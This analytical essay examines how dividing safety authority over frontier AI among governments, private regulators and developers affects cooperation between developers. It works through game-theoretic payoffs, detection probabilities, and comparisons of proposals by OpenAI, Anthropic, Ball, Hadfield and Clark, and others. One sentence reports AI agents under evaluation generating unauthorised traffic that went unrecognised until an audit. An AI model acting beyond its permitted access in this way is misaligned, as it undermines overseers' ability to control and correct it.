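# Dividing authority over frontier AI: when several governing bodies help or hinder cooperation between developers

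## What it means to divide authority over frontier AI

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a few developers train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Safety authority is the power to set safety standards for these developers, test their models, audit the companies, block a training run or a release, or punish a breach. The European Union, national governments and American states have some of this authority, private evaluators have a little, and the developers keep a good deal. A governing body is any organisation, public or private, that has a share. Gasser's *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field* describes this arrangement as many centres of decision with overlapping responsibilities and no one with final authority over the whole.

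Developers compete hard, and each has reasons to skimp on safety if it expects the others to. Several governing bodies might restrain them better than one, because one body may catch what another misses. Or the bodies might obstruct each other and delay agreements that would let developers slow down together. Both effects are real, and simple arithmetic shows how each arises.

### The powers inside safety authority

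A governing body can hold one part of safety authority without the others, so it helps to distinguish them. Setting standards means deciding what counts as safe enough, such as which dangerous abilities a model may not have at release. Testing examines the model against that standard. Auditing examines the developer, including its records, its procedures, and whether its staff did what the company publicly said they would do. Blocking stops a training run or a release before it happens, while punishing imposes a penalty afterwards.

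Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests some concrete forms this authority could take, including risk assessments, reports on how data centres use their computing power, and gates that a model must pass before release. These differ a lot in strength, since a usage report only gives a government information while a release gate gives it a veto.

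Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, sort the powers more coarsely, into building, checking and stopping, and object that these are held by different parties with no structure connecting them. Companies build and decide. Outside evaluators can inspect and warn but cannot stop anything. Governments can regulate, but only within their borders. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) likewise treats governance as a matter of who holds the decisive right to authorise, delay, escalate or deny. This is a useful corrective to counting institutions, because ten organisations may test a model while its developer alone decides whether to release it. A fine comes too late to prevent a release that nobody can reverse.

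### Territory, function and delegation

Authority can be divided by territory, with each government regulating within its own borders, so two governments can regulate the same model if it is sold in both places. It can also be divided by function, with one body setting standards, another testing and perhaps a third imposing fines. Under delegation, a private body receives some of the authority. For example, a government might license auditors, or a developer might admit an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing access to its staff, systems and training process. Most real arrangements combine all three.

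Formal decentralisation is a division of authority set down in law or an agreement. It settles who may act, but not whether they act independently. To test for independence, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask who can fire the supervisor and who pays. They point to NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks life-critical software. Their counterexample is the Boeing 737 MAX, which had two crashes that killed 346 people. The regulator had let the manufacturer check its own aircraft, so although there were formally two bodies, there was roughly one for the checks that mattered.

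Independence also doesn't guarantee that a body will use its powers. The Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but Rosenbacke and colleagues note that it never used the strongest ones before the bank collapsed in 2023.

### Polycentric governance

The theory of many-centred government comes from an argument about American cities. Reformers in the 1950s thought the many counties, towns and special districts in a typical metropolis were chaotic and wanted to merge them into one large unit. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961), in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*, replied that people should study how this arrangement worked before condemning it. They called it polycentric, meaning that it had many formally independent centres of decision, but treated whether the centres actually operated independently as an empirical question.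 The centres count as a system only to the extent that they take account of one another, by competing, making contracts or using a common means of settling disputes.

Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren drew their best evidence from Los Angeles County. After the city of Lakewood incorporated in 1954, new cities there could buy services such as police patrols and street maintenance from the county, and some services from a neighbouring city or a private firm. The county became more responsive as a result. But they limited the lesson to services whose effects stay inside the buyer's boundaries. Competition works badly when one jurisdiction's decisions have spillovers, meaning costs or benefits for people outside it. A town that enforces pollution rules alone puts its own firms at a disadvantage, so each town excuses its inaction by pointing to the others. For such cases, they wanted mechanisms that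 covered the whole problem, with sanctions if necessary.

Frontier AI looks much more like smog than like street maintenance, because people far from the developer's home jurisdiction can use a model or suffer from its failures.

Elinor Ostrom spent decades testing the theory. She and her colleagues compared police departments and never found a large one that provided direct services to citizens better than smaller ones in the same metropolitan area. *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (Ostrom, 2010) applied the argument to climate policy, where she thought waiting for a global treaty was the riskiest course. Her case depended on people accepting costly rules, which they do when they are well informed, can earn a reputation for keeping their word, and trust that most others are complying. In an earlier version, *A polycentric approach for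 coping with climate change* (Ostrom, 2009), she also argued that the smaller units need information networks to link them, and monitoring at all levels.

She was frank about what goes wrong, and listed five dangers:

- leakage, when an activity moves to a place with weaker rules
- inconsistent policies, which raise costs for firms working in several places
- inadequate certification
- gaming of the rules
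- free riding on other people's efforts

She wrote that polycentric systems are "not a panacea". As evidence of the certification problem, she cited a review of 93 carbon-reduction projects. In most of them, the consultants hired to validate the savings lacked the necessary knowledge and spent only a few hours on each case.

One part of her climate argument seems weak when applied to AI. Cities and households that cut emissions also got lower energy bills or cleaner air, so they had a local reason to act first. A state that makes a developer more careful may get only a small share of the benefit, while it bears the risk that the developer leaves.

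It is also unclear whether AI governance yet passes the 1961 test. Gasser finds that lawmakers borrow from each other, and members of the US Congress have consulted one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the EU's AI Act. But if Rosenbacke and colleagues are right that nothing connects the power to check with the power to stop, the many centres of AI governance are only beginning to form a system.

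### Cooperation between whom?

Whether governing bodies cooperate with each other is a separate question from whether developers do, though discussions of divided authority often conflate the two. Governments could agree on a common standard so weak that developers race exactly as before, or developers could keep to a shared testing rule while their regulators quarrel over jurisdiction. The Los Angeles pollution example shows that governing bodies can face the same cooperation problem as the firms they regulate, but solving it among governments does not automatically solve it among firms.

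*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses "cooperation" between developers in a fairly narrow sense, to mean maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety on the understanding that others will do the same. Companies that cooperate in this sense can still compete over research and products.

### The developers' game

Developers often say that they would prefer a slower race but cannot leave it on their own. This complaint was behind the September 2026 call to slow development. Two months earlier, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a similar petition.

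A small game with invented payoffs shows the structure. Two developers, A and B, each choose between taking care and racing. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had been careful.

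Now let a governing body impose a penalty *F* on a developer that races, with probability *p*. The expected penalty is *pF*. Against a careful rival, racing now yields 4 − *pF*, which is worse than 3 when *pF* exceeds 1. Against a racing rival it yields 2 − *pF*, which is worse than 1 under the same condition. Once *pF* is greater than 1, care is the better choice in both cases. (The two thresholds coincide only because these payoffs make racing worth exactly one extra unit either way.)

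A penalty is one of several ways to change the game. Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation easier, and four of them correspond to cells of the table. Shared upside is the value of mutual care, shown as the 3. Low exposure means that a careful developer loses little if its rival races, which would raise the 1. Low advantage means a smaller prize for racing alone, which would lower the 4, and shared downside means a worse result when everyone races, which would lower the 2. Fines lower the 4 and the 2. The fifth factor is trust, each developer's confidence that the other will be careful.

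Trust alone doesn't lead to cooperation in the table above, because racing has the higher payoff even against a rival certain to be careful. Trust would matter if mutual care were worth more, say 4.5 to each developer, perhaps because customers paid more for safe products. A developer would then do better by being careful if it thought the chance of its rival being careful was above two thirds. Askell and colleagues add that trust and distrust are both self-reinforcing, and that a close race between the leaders makes cooperation harder.

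The game is probably too pessimistic in some respects. Real developers meet repeatedly and can retaliate against bad behaviour, which gives them a reason to behave well from the start. *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009) describes experiments on shared resources in which simply letting participants talk raised their joint payoffs, contrary to the predictions of game theory. Unlike developers, though, those participants had no investors to satisfy. Askell and colleagues also warn that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a game played once. Their model, like this one, treats care as all or nothing and assumes that each company can see what the other is doing, though other models relax the latter assumption.

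### What happens when there are more bodies

Suppose one governing body catches a racing developer with probability 0.2, and the penalty is 2.5. The expected penalty is 0.5, so the developer still gains by racing. A probability that low is not absurd, because even insiders miss things. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from AI agents under evaluation in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July.

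If two more bodies have the same chance of success, and any one of them can trigger a penalty that is imposed only once, the developer escapes only if all three miss. The probability of that is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, so the probability of detection rises from 0.2 to about 0.49. The expected penalty rises to about 1.22, and care becomes the better choice, although no single body has become more competent or more severe.

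Now suppose the developers need official approval for a cooperative agreement, such as a limit on how fast they raise their models' capabilities. If each body would approve with probability 0.8, the chance that three all approve is again 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Extra bodies therefore hurt when all of them must agree, although they help when any one of them can act alone.

Both results assume that the bodies succeed or refuse independently of one another, which will often be false. Three agencies that all rely on the developer's own test report will tend to miss the same breach, and if they always do, the probability of detection stays at 0.2. With the penalty at 2.5, that probability has to exceed 0.4 for care to be the developer's better choice. If the three bodies act as one in more than about 31% of cases and independently in the rest, detection falls below that threshold. Acting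 as one also makes joint approval more likely, since bodies that always decide alike approve with probability 0.8, however many there are. Making regulators more alike therefore makes agreements between developers easier but weakens the check on cheating.

Each body may also monitor less carefully because it relies on the others. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, objected that earlier work on overlapping agencies had taken their behaviour as given and so missed this sort of problem. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, showed that free riding can make a system with more backups less reliable. If each of the three bodies lets its chance of detection slip only from 0.2 to 0.15, the combined chance is 0.39, the expected penalty drops just below 1, and racing becomes worthwhile again.

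False alarms weaken deterrence. If each body wrongly penalises a careful developer with probability 0.05, the probability that at least one of three does so is 0.14. Careful developers then face an expected penalty too, which reduces the gap between the expected penalties for racing and for being careful to about 0.86, too small to deter racing.

Pressman and Wildavsky (1973) made a similar calculation in *Implementation*, a study of a federal economic development programme in Oakland. They found that the programme's chance of success fell sharply with each extra clearance it needed, even when each clearance was likely. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, objected that the result depended on its assumptions, that the probabilities had no empirical basis, and that the model fitted only one special case. The objection also applies here, since nobody has measured the 0.2 or the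 0.8. Refusals are also not always final. If each body that refuses gets one more independent chance to approve, the probability that a given body eventually agrees rises to 0.96, and the probability that all three agree rises to 0.88.

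## Proposals for who should hold which powers

Most proposals for governing frontier AI call for someone to set standards, test models and punish breaches. They differ on who should do each job, and especially on whether anyone outside the developer should be able to stop a release. Comparing them therefore means identifying who holds each power and what happens when the holders disagree. Every design also relies at some step on separate bodies cooperating, sometimes with no explanation of why they would.

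### One central body or many

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, looked for lessons in the history of international agreements. They defined centralisation as the degree to which a single global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates AI. They deliberately left the institution's exact powers open and weighed six considerations.

Political power is a reason to prefer a central body. The World Trade Organization (WTO) became so strong that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Environmental policy had no such central body. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons even though they are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took almost three decades to resolve the contradiction.

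Efficiency and participation are also reasons to favour a single body. States pay repeatedly for travel, reporting and secretariats under hundreds of overlapping environmental agreements, and poorer states and civil society groups can't afford these expenses. Separate AI bodies would also have to compete for the same few machine learning experts.

But central bodies are slow and brittle. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The Uruguay Round, which began in 1986 and grew to 125 parties, took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. A single institution also gives lobbyists a single target, although having many forums favours powerful actors too, because only they can afford to send people to all of them. If a single institution fails, the whole system fails, whereas a decentralised system fails completely only if all its parts fail at once, which may happen if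 they share a flaw.

A central body also faces a tradeoff between strict rules, which keep countries out, and lax ones, which achieve little. Negotiators weakened the legal obligations in the Paris Agreement on climate change so that the US president could join without the Senate's approval, but the United States later left.

The other two considerations can each count for or against a central body. Forum shopping let campaigners leave stalled talks and win a ban on landmines, but it also let rich states move intellectual property rules from one organisation to another over the protests of developing states. Policy coordination is easier with a central body but can also emerge without one, as when scattered trade agreements came together in the WTO, though that took decades.

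Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could be worth having, but a bad one might entrench itself and obstruct better efforts, which they call "a fate worse than fragmentation". In the meantime, they want someone to monitor whether existing bodies contradict each other, support each other and fill gaps.

The warning about entrenchment seems right, but both routes look too slow for frontier AI. A central body takes years to negotiate, and spontaneous coordination has taken longer. States would also have to agree to create a central body and hand over authority to it, and the paper mostly gives reasons to expect them to refuse. The states that lead in AI have resisted international rules on landmines and cyberwarfare. Smaller agreements among a critical mass of countries might work without them, but a country outside such an agreement could still host a developer that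 races.

### A network of networks

OpenAI's Sam Altman and UN Secretary-General António Guterres have called for an AI body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would be close to a central authority. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue that this is premature. They prefer the present mixture of safety institutes, standards organisations, the G7, the OECD, UN bodies and shifting coalitions, which they call a network of networks. In their view, if one body stalls, another can carry on, and duplicated work serves as a natural experiment.

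They also appeal to Metcalfe's law, which holds that a network's value grows with the square of the number of points it connects. Ten bodies form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so information could spread much faster. But someone also has to maintain the relationship between each pair, and the two bodies' rules might conflict.

One model for dividing authority over frontier AI is the internet, which has no central governing body. Loose organisations of engineers, companies and other interested parties maintain its standards. The precedent is impressive, but the problem was different. Network operators have a selfish reason to comply, because ignoring the common protocols would cut them off from everyone else. An AI developer may instead gain a lead over its rivals by ignoring a common safety standard.

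Kerry and colleagues argue that governments would cooperate because none can handle the technology alone and because compatible rules help companies sell the same product everywhere. These reasons convincingly explain why countries might adopt common vocabulary or risk assessments, but not why one would accept a burdensome limit on its own developers. Kerry and colleagues expect the deepest cooperation among allies, and describe cooperation between the United States and China as tentative and narrow.

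### Private regulators under public licence

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose dividing authority by function. A government would decide what outcomes it wants and license several private organisations to regulate developers. Each developer would have to buy regulation from one of these organisations, but could choose which and switch between them. The private regulator would write and enforce the technical rules. In the 2023 version of *Regulatory Markets*, the regulator's power to collect fines or impose requirements comes from both its contract with the developer and the government's authorisation. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such a scheme would regulate.

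*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier version of the proposal, addresses the worry that developers will buy the most lenient regulation available. Regulators would compete on price and efficiency but not on quality, because a regulator that failed to achieve the outcomes the government sets would lose its licence.

A market for regulators works only if the government can tell whether each regulator is achieving the goals set for it. The government could judge road safety by counting accidents, but catastrophes are too rare for this method. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict regulator's clients have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lax regulator's clients have a 2% chance. After five years, the strict regulator has a clean record with probability 0.995, and the lax one with probability 0.90. A clean record would therefore barely help the government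 tell them apart, even though one is twenty times as dangerous as the other. The government would have to judge the regulators' methods, which requires the technical expertise that the scheme was supposed to get from the market.

How a government pays regulators also matters. *Both eyes open* (2023) models private regulators competing for AI companies as clients while a government sets the regulators' incentives. Rewarding regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour works poorly, since a regulator whose clients behave well earns nothing for its vigilance. The paper recommends "vigilant incentives", under which regulators receive a reward unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. But this again requires the government to be able to spot what the regulator missed.

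*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary market in private governance. A government commission would license private bodies to publish safety standards and audit developers once a year. A developer that opted in and earned a certificate couldn't be sued in tort (the law of civil wrongs) when somebody else misused its model to cause harm. It would lose this protection if it were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body revoked its certificate.

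Ball opposes a central regulator for two main reasons. First, AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers and many others, who could all lobby a single agency for restrictions that protect their jobs. Second, Congress may not fund it. The office that enforces export controls on AI chips has bipartisan support but lacks the money and modern computer systems to enforce them properly.

Ball also proposes a safeguard against lenient certifiers. If the commission revokes a certifier's licence, every developer that used it loses protection, including those that did nothing wrong. He intends this to make a lax certifier more expensive to use as more developers crowd into it. Suppose the protection is worth $500 million to each developer, and each client of a lax certifier has an independent 4% chance of causing a scandal that ends the certifier's licence. A sole client expects to lose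 $20 million. With four clients, the chance of a scandal rises to about 15%, and each client expects to lose about $75 million.

But revocation also gets harder as more developers face it, because there are only a few frontier developers and a commission might hesitate to strip most of them of protection at once. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and expects the commission to use it only for serious misconduct. If developers expect that too, the 4% is too high. No one in this scheme can block a release, either. A developer that dislikes its certifier's demands can switch to another certifier or go back to ordinary liability.

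Hadfield and Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit, have proposed a similar scheme, which reached the California legislature as SB 813, according to Fathom's notice of their interview on the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he published his proposal. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises both kinds of private regulation and proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, because insurers lose their own money if they underestimate the risk. That gives an insurer a reason to be careful, but it can't lose more than it has, so it has little reason to distinguish a disaster that would bankrupt it from one ten times worse.

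### The developers' federal plans

OpenAI and Anthropic published competing plans for the United States within eight days of each other in June 2026. Both plans would require developers to assess severe risks, publish the results, report serious incidents and admit outside assessors, but they differ over the power to block.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes "reverse federalism", in which states write frontier safety laws first, Congress turns their common elements into a national law, and that law displaces state laws on the same risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. It could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would publish CAISI's findings and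 its own response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

In a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Khan (2026) examines what it would take to make this plan work. The critique has the same title as the plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Khan points out that the evaluation requirement is weakest when CAISI is busiest. If CAISI could finish ten evaluations a year on time and developers submitted fifteen models, five could be released without a completed evaluation. Developers might benefit from submitting models when the queue was long. Khan suggests giving late evaluations a time-limited extension by default, which would remove that incentive.

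Khan's other main worry is that there could be a period with no working law at either level, because Congress can displace state laws in a day but CAISI needs years to build up methods and staff. OpenAI partly anticipates this, since it wants the national framework in place before state laws give way. But it also wants compulsory evaluation to wait until CAISI has enough expertise, and doesn't make clear whether the framework counts as "in place" before then. Settling definitions may also take a while. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

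OpenAI's plan relies most heavily on cooperation for measuring recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. Developers would share their measurements with CAISI and help it work out the methods. OpenAI argues that competition could intensify without shared measurements. Developers as a group would therefore benefit from sharing, but each would also be handing over the evidence for restricting it, and would prefer a benchmark that made its own models look safe. Khan recommends that CAISI publish its methods, have them independently validated and keep the final say over them. She adds that with only about five frontier developers, government staff could do the assessments themselves, so Congress need not create a private industry to do them.

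Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes a government agency that can block or deter dangerous deployments. The rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Each developer would hire at least one independent evaluator, who would see the developer's unredacted risk report and publish a review of it.

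The agency could act on four kinds of violation: missing documents, an unqualified evaluator or one with a conflict of interest, too little time or access for the evaluation, or a finding that the developer's models pose a significant risk of catastrophe. It could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

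In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published alongside the framework, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares this to aviation regulation, which keeps unsafe aircraft from flying. The framework is somewhat weaker. Its fourth violation concerns models "as deployed", and its standard ban applies to the developer's next model, so the power would often apply only after a risky model had been released.

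Anthropic also lists optional safeguards against an overbearing agency. One would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk, so it would need a finding by the evaluator or the developer. Another would make it go to court for every remedy. With both, a model could be blocked as too dangerous only if the evaluator or developer found the danger, the agency sued and a court agreed. If each step independently had an 80% chance of happening, the chance of blocking the model would be only about 51%. The same calculation applies to a cooperative agreement that needs three approvals, but here the extra bodies protect the developer that races.

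Anthropic's proposal gives evaluators stronger reasons to be honest than most proposals do. The agency could rate evaluators on the rigour of their reasoning and assign the best ones to developers at random, and a common fund could pay them. An evaluator would then gain little by pleasing the company it reviewed. A developer could not protect itself by withholding information from its evaluator, because giving inadequate access would itself be a violation. The proposal's weakness is that, as Anthropic concedes, a mature community of independent evaluators does not yet exist.

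Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The revenue and spending thresholds partly address this criticism by exempting small firms. But Khan's objection to OpenAI's audits also applies here, because the requirements burden a challenger just as it reaches the frontier.

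### Separate levers for developers, buyers and investors

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose starting with measures that need no new law. They ask developers to publish who inside the company can stop a release, who outside it checks the decision, and what must happen before the next step when development outpaces review. Each developer would also publish how long a new model took to build and how long its independent review took. One developer can do this alone, without revealing anything about its models' capabilities.

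The next step would be a contract placing a supervisor inside each developer, with money from a pooled fund and authority to stop training runs above a set size, releases of models above a set capability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a test environment. To protect whoever signs first, the contract would take effect only once a set number of developers had signed. When developers sign, this deals well with the fear of slowing down alone. It does less afterwards, since a developer facing an expensive stop could withdraw or move the work elsewhere. The paper accepts that a statute will be needed for unwilling developers.

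Until then, pressure has to come from buyers and funders. Hospitals and banks would ask suppliers the same questions before buying, investors would vote based on the answers, and legislatures would attach the questions to defence budgets. The paper predicts a race to the top, because a hospital can adopt an AI system only as fast as it can defend its decisions to patients, and will prefer a developer that can show who checked the system.

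This incentive is real, but it covers only some of the risks. A hospital cares a lot about whether a model misreads its scans, but has much less reason to care whether the model helps a stranger attack a power grid, because most of that harm falls on other people. Large investment funds are more promising, since they own shares in nearly every big company and the damage would reduce the value of their other holdings. But each fund would bear only a small part of that damage and the whole cost of avoiding a profitable developer. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that the race to the top happens only if buyers and owners act on the answers, but they don't show that enough of them would.

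Nor is it clear who settles disputes. The supervisor's concerns would go to a senior manager, then to the developer's board and finally to an independent body, which alone could extend an emergency stop. Yet the paper's own outline of that body limits it to judging published answers, and says it is not a regulator, an evaluator or a standards body. Somebody would have to resolve this before signing the contract. (Three of the paper's authors also work on tools for the kind of decision review that it recommends.)

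### The designs side by side

Cihon and colleagues left the powers of a central body open, so it has no row here.

| Design | Sets standards | Tests | Can block | Punishes | If bodies disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network (Kerry and colleagues) | Governments and international standards bodies | Developers, safety institutes and outside experts | National governments, where their laws allow | National governments | Countries form separate coalitions |
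| Regulatory markets (Hadfield and Clark) | Government sets outcomes, private regulators set rules | Private regulators | Private regulators, if their authority extends that far | Private regulators; government can revoke their licences | Developer can switch regulator |
| Opt-in certification (Ball) | Private certifiers | Private certifiers | Nobody | Certifier or commission removes liability protection | Developer can switch or leave |
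| Federal agency (Anthropic) | Congress and the agency | Developer and independent evaluator | Agency, perhaps only through a court | Agency, perhaps only through a court | Evaluator publishes its view; agency and courts decide |
| Reverse federalism (OpenAI) | Congress and CAISI | Developer, CAISI and certified assessors | Nobody but the developer | Government penalties and liability | Developer decides and publishes its reasons |
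| Separate levers (Rosenbacke and colleagues) | Developer at first, later an independent body | Supervisor inside the developer | Supervisor, once a contract exists | Buyers and investors, later the law | Board, then the independent body |

Only two of the six proposals clearly give an outsider the power to stop a developer, and both limit that power. One makes it subject to the courts, and the other requires the developer to sign a contract first. Private regulators might also have this power, depending on what governments authorised. In the regulatory markets and the certification scheme, developers may leave over a disagreement, so a strict regulator risks losing the developers it oversees. Anthropic's random assignment addresses this problem most directly. A government could add it to a regulatory market, but that would remove much of the competition the market is meant to rely on.

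The last column mostly covers disputes within one country. If the American agency blocked a model that another government welcomed, the developer's best move might be to release it in that other country.

### One project or several

All these designs assume that several developers will go on competing. A more drastic solution is to merge them. The research organisation Forethought published *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* in December 2024, amid talk of a "Manhattan Project" for AI. The piece examines merging projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

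Combining A and B into one organisation is attractive because, in the developers' game, neither can then gain by racing while the other is careful, so the race between them ends. The race with China might continue. Pooling the computing power of several companies could speed up the American effort, and China might respond by speeding up its own. The effect on security is also uncertain, because one project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it might provoke larger and earlier attacks.

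The main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. It would have no Western rival, would be closely tied to the US government, and would probably give the rest of the world less access to advanced AI. It would also weaken the checks that come from having several developers. Customers could not turn to a safer competitor, and a government that ran the project would be supervising itself. Forethought finds it very unclear whether merging would be good overall, but tentatively guesses that it would be bad because of the concentration of power.

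Merging also requires cooperation. Rival companies would have to agree to it, or a government would have to force them, and allied countries would have to accept a project they did not control. Forethought later addressed this last problem by comparing UN-led, single-government, private and coalition models and examining what voting rules might make a US-led coalition viable.

Much of the case for merging Western AI projects depends on how far government regulation can reduce racing between them, which Forethought lists among its uncertainties. If regulation can do so reliably, merging the projects gains little and gives up a lot. If regulators start competing to attract or keep developers, the case for a single project gets stronger.

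## When regulators compete, and in which direction

Regulators compete when they change their rules, or how strictly they enforce them, to attract, keep or influence the firms they regulate. Separate regulators can end up with rules that are too weak, too strict or, under some conditions, about right. The usual worry is a race to the bottom, in which governments keep weakening their rules to compete with each other.

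*The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability* (Swire, 1996) separates two questions that the phrase "race to the bottom" combines. One is whether competition makes rules laxer or stricter, and the other is whether the result is desirable. American company law shows the difference. New Jersey and Delaware attracted companies by relaxing their rules on incorporation, and in 1933 Justice Louis Brandeis described the race between states as "one not of diligence but of laxity". The law professors William Cary and Ralph Winter both accepted that the rules had become laxer, but Cary thought this harmed shareholders, while Winter thought it helped them.

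### The case for letting regulators compete

The optimistic view goes back to Charles Tiebout's *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956). Tiebout imagined households choosing towns as shoppers choose goods, each moving to the one whose taxes and services suited it best. He assumed that households could move freely, knew what every town offered, had many towns to choose from and didn't need to live near a job. He also assumed that nothing one town did affected people in another.

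Oates and Schwab (1988), in *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions*, applied similar reasoning to governments that compete for investment. Each government in their model sets a tax on capital and a limit on pollution. They showed that these choices would be the best ones for society, given a long list of assumptions:

- Capital goes wherever it earns most after tax, while workers stay put and work where they live.
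- The residents of a jurisdiction all have the same tastes and skills, and all have jobs.
- Every jurisdiction makes the same product for a national market, under perfect competition and with no advantage to large-scale production.
- Pollution never crosses a border.
- Officials know what their rules will do, and do what voters want.
- No government chooses its rules by anticipating how the others will react.

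More capital raises wages, so each government wants to attract it. A government won't tax capital beyond the cost of the public services that capital uses, because the lost wages would exceed the revenue. It won't subsidise capital either, because the subsidy would cost more than the extra wages. It then tightens its pollution limit until the wages residents would lose for slightly cleaner air equal what that air is worth to them. Since residents bear the whole cost and get the whole benefit, the choice that is best for them is also best for society.

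The result changes if the net tax is not zero. Revesz (1997) explains in *Federalism and Environmental Regulation* that a government that profits from each new factory will relax its pollution rules too much in order to attract more. One that loses money on each factory, perhaps because it offered a tax break to win a famous company, will make its rules too strict.

### Revesz and his critics

Richard Revesz used this model to attack the main argument for national environmental standards, that states face a prisoner's dilemma much like the developers' game. Swire illustrates that argument with two identical states that start with the right standard, 7 on a ten-point scale. One relaxes its standard to attract factories, and the other follows. Both end up at 4, with the same number of factories as before and dirtier air.

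Revesz replied that a state competing for industry is selling the right to locate there. Competition between sellers of ordinary goods is normally good, so anyone who thinks competition between states is bad should explain the difference. He considered several possible differences and rejected them. For example, a state doesn't go bankrupt if it ruins its residents' health, but that would be just as true if firms could never move. He accepted that competition would sometimes make rules too lax, but it would also sometimes make them too strict, which would call for a national maximum rather than a national minimum.

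He also argued that a national standard would only shift the race to other policies. If states can't compete by relaxing pollution rules, they can relax worker safety rules, and if Congress fixes those too, they can cut taxes until they can't pay for public services. Ending the race would mean ending state autonomy. This objection is serious for factory standards but weaker for frontier AI, because a tax break mostly costs the residents of the state that grants it, whereas a lax safety rule could harm people everywhere. A national AI law that made states compete with tax breaks instead of weak safety rules would probably be an improvement.

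Swire granted that the economic models were powerful but thought their assumptions removed most of what makes environmental law difficult. He objected to three of them. Pollution crosses borders, he argued, and harms future generations, who don't vote. Officials don't know how many factories a weaker rule would attract, how far wages would rise, how much pollution would follow or how residents would weigh the higher wages against the pollution. And officials often don't do what voters want, because a few firms with a lot to lose from a rule will lobby harder than millions of people who each gain a little from it. He added that the models had excluded the prisoner's dilemma rather than refuted it, since governments in them never respond strategically to each other.

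Revesz had always agreed that pollution crossing state borders justifies federal regulation. His *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation* (1997) argues that the firms that lobby states also lobby Congress, so critics need to show that national politics produces better results. He also notes that firms sometimes lobby for strict rules to keep out competitors.

Swire's argument seems the stronger one for frontier AI. A regulator deciding whether to delay a release by three months would need to know how much risk the delay removes, and nobody can measure that with any confidence. But his argument shows only that competing regulators will make mistakes, not in which direction.

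### How spillovers push rules in both directions

Suppose a safety rule has strictness *s*, from 0 to 10. The marginal benefit, meaning the benefit of one more unit of strictness, is 100 − 10*s*. It falls as *s* rises because the first precautions do the most good. The marginal cost is 10*s*, which rises because developers take the cheapest precautions first. The best rule for everyone together sets the two equal, so 100 − 10*s* = 10*s*, and *s* = 5. The total net benefit, 100*s* − 10*s*², is then 250.

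Suppose a jurisdiction counts only a share *a* of the benefit, because the rest goes to people elsewhere, and bears only a share *b* of the cost. It sets *a*(100 − 10*s*) equal to *b*(10*s*), so it chooses *s* = 10*a*/(*a* + *b*).

| Share of benefit counted | Share of cost borne | Strictness chosen | Net benefit to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 5 | 250 |
| A tenth | All | 0.91 | 83 |
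| A tenth | A twentieth | 6.67 | 222 |
| A tenth | A tenth | 5 | 250 |

The second row could describe a state that hosts a developer. If strict rules slow the company down, the state loses jobs and tax revenue, while most of the people the rules protect live elsewhere. It therefore sets its rule at 0.91, and the world loses two thirds of the possible gain. The third row could describe a country that uses AI but has few AI companies of its own. It loses little from strict rules, so it sets its rule at 6.67. Regulators therefore choose weaker rules when much of the harm from AI falls on outsiders, and stricter rules when outsiders bear much of the economic cost of regulation.

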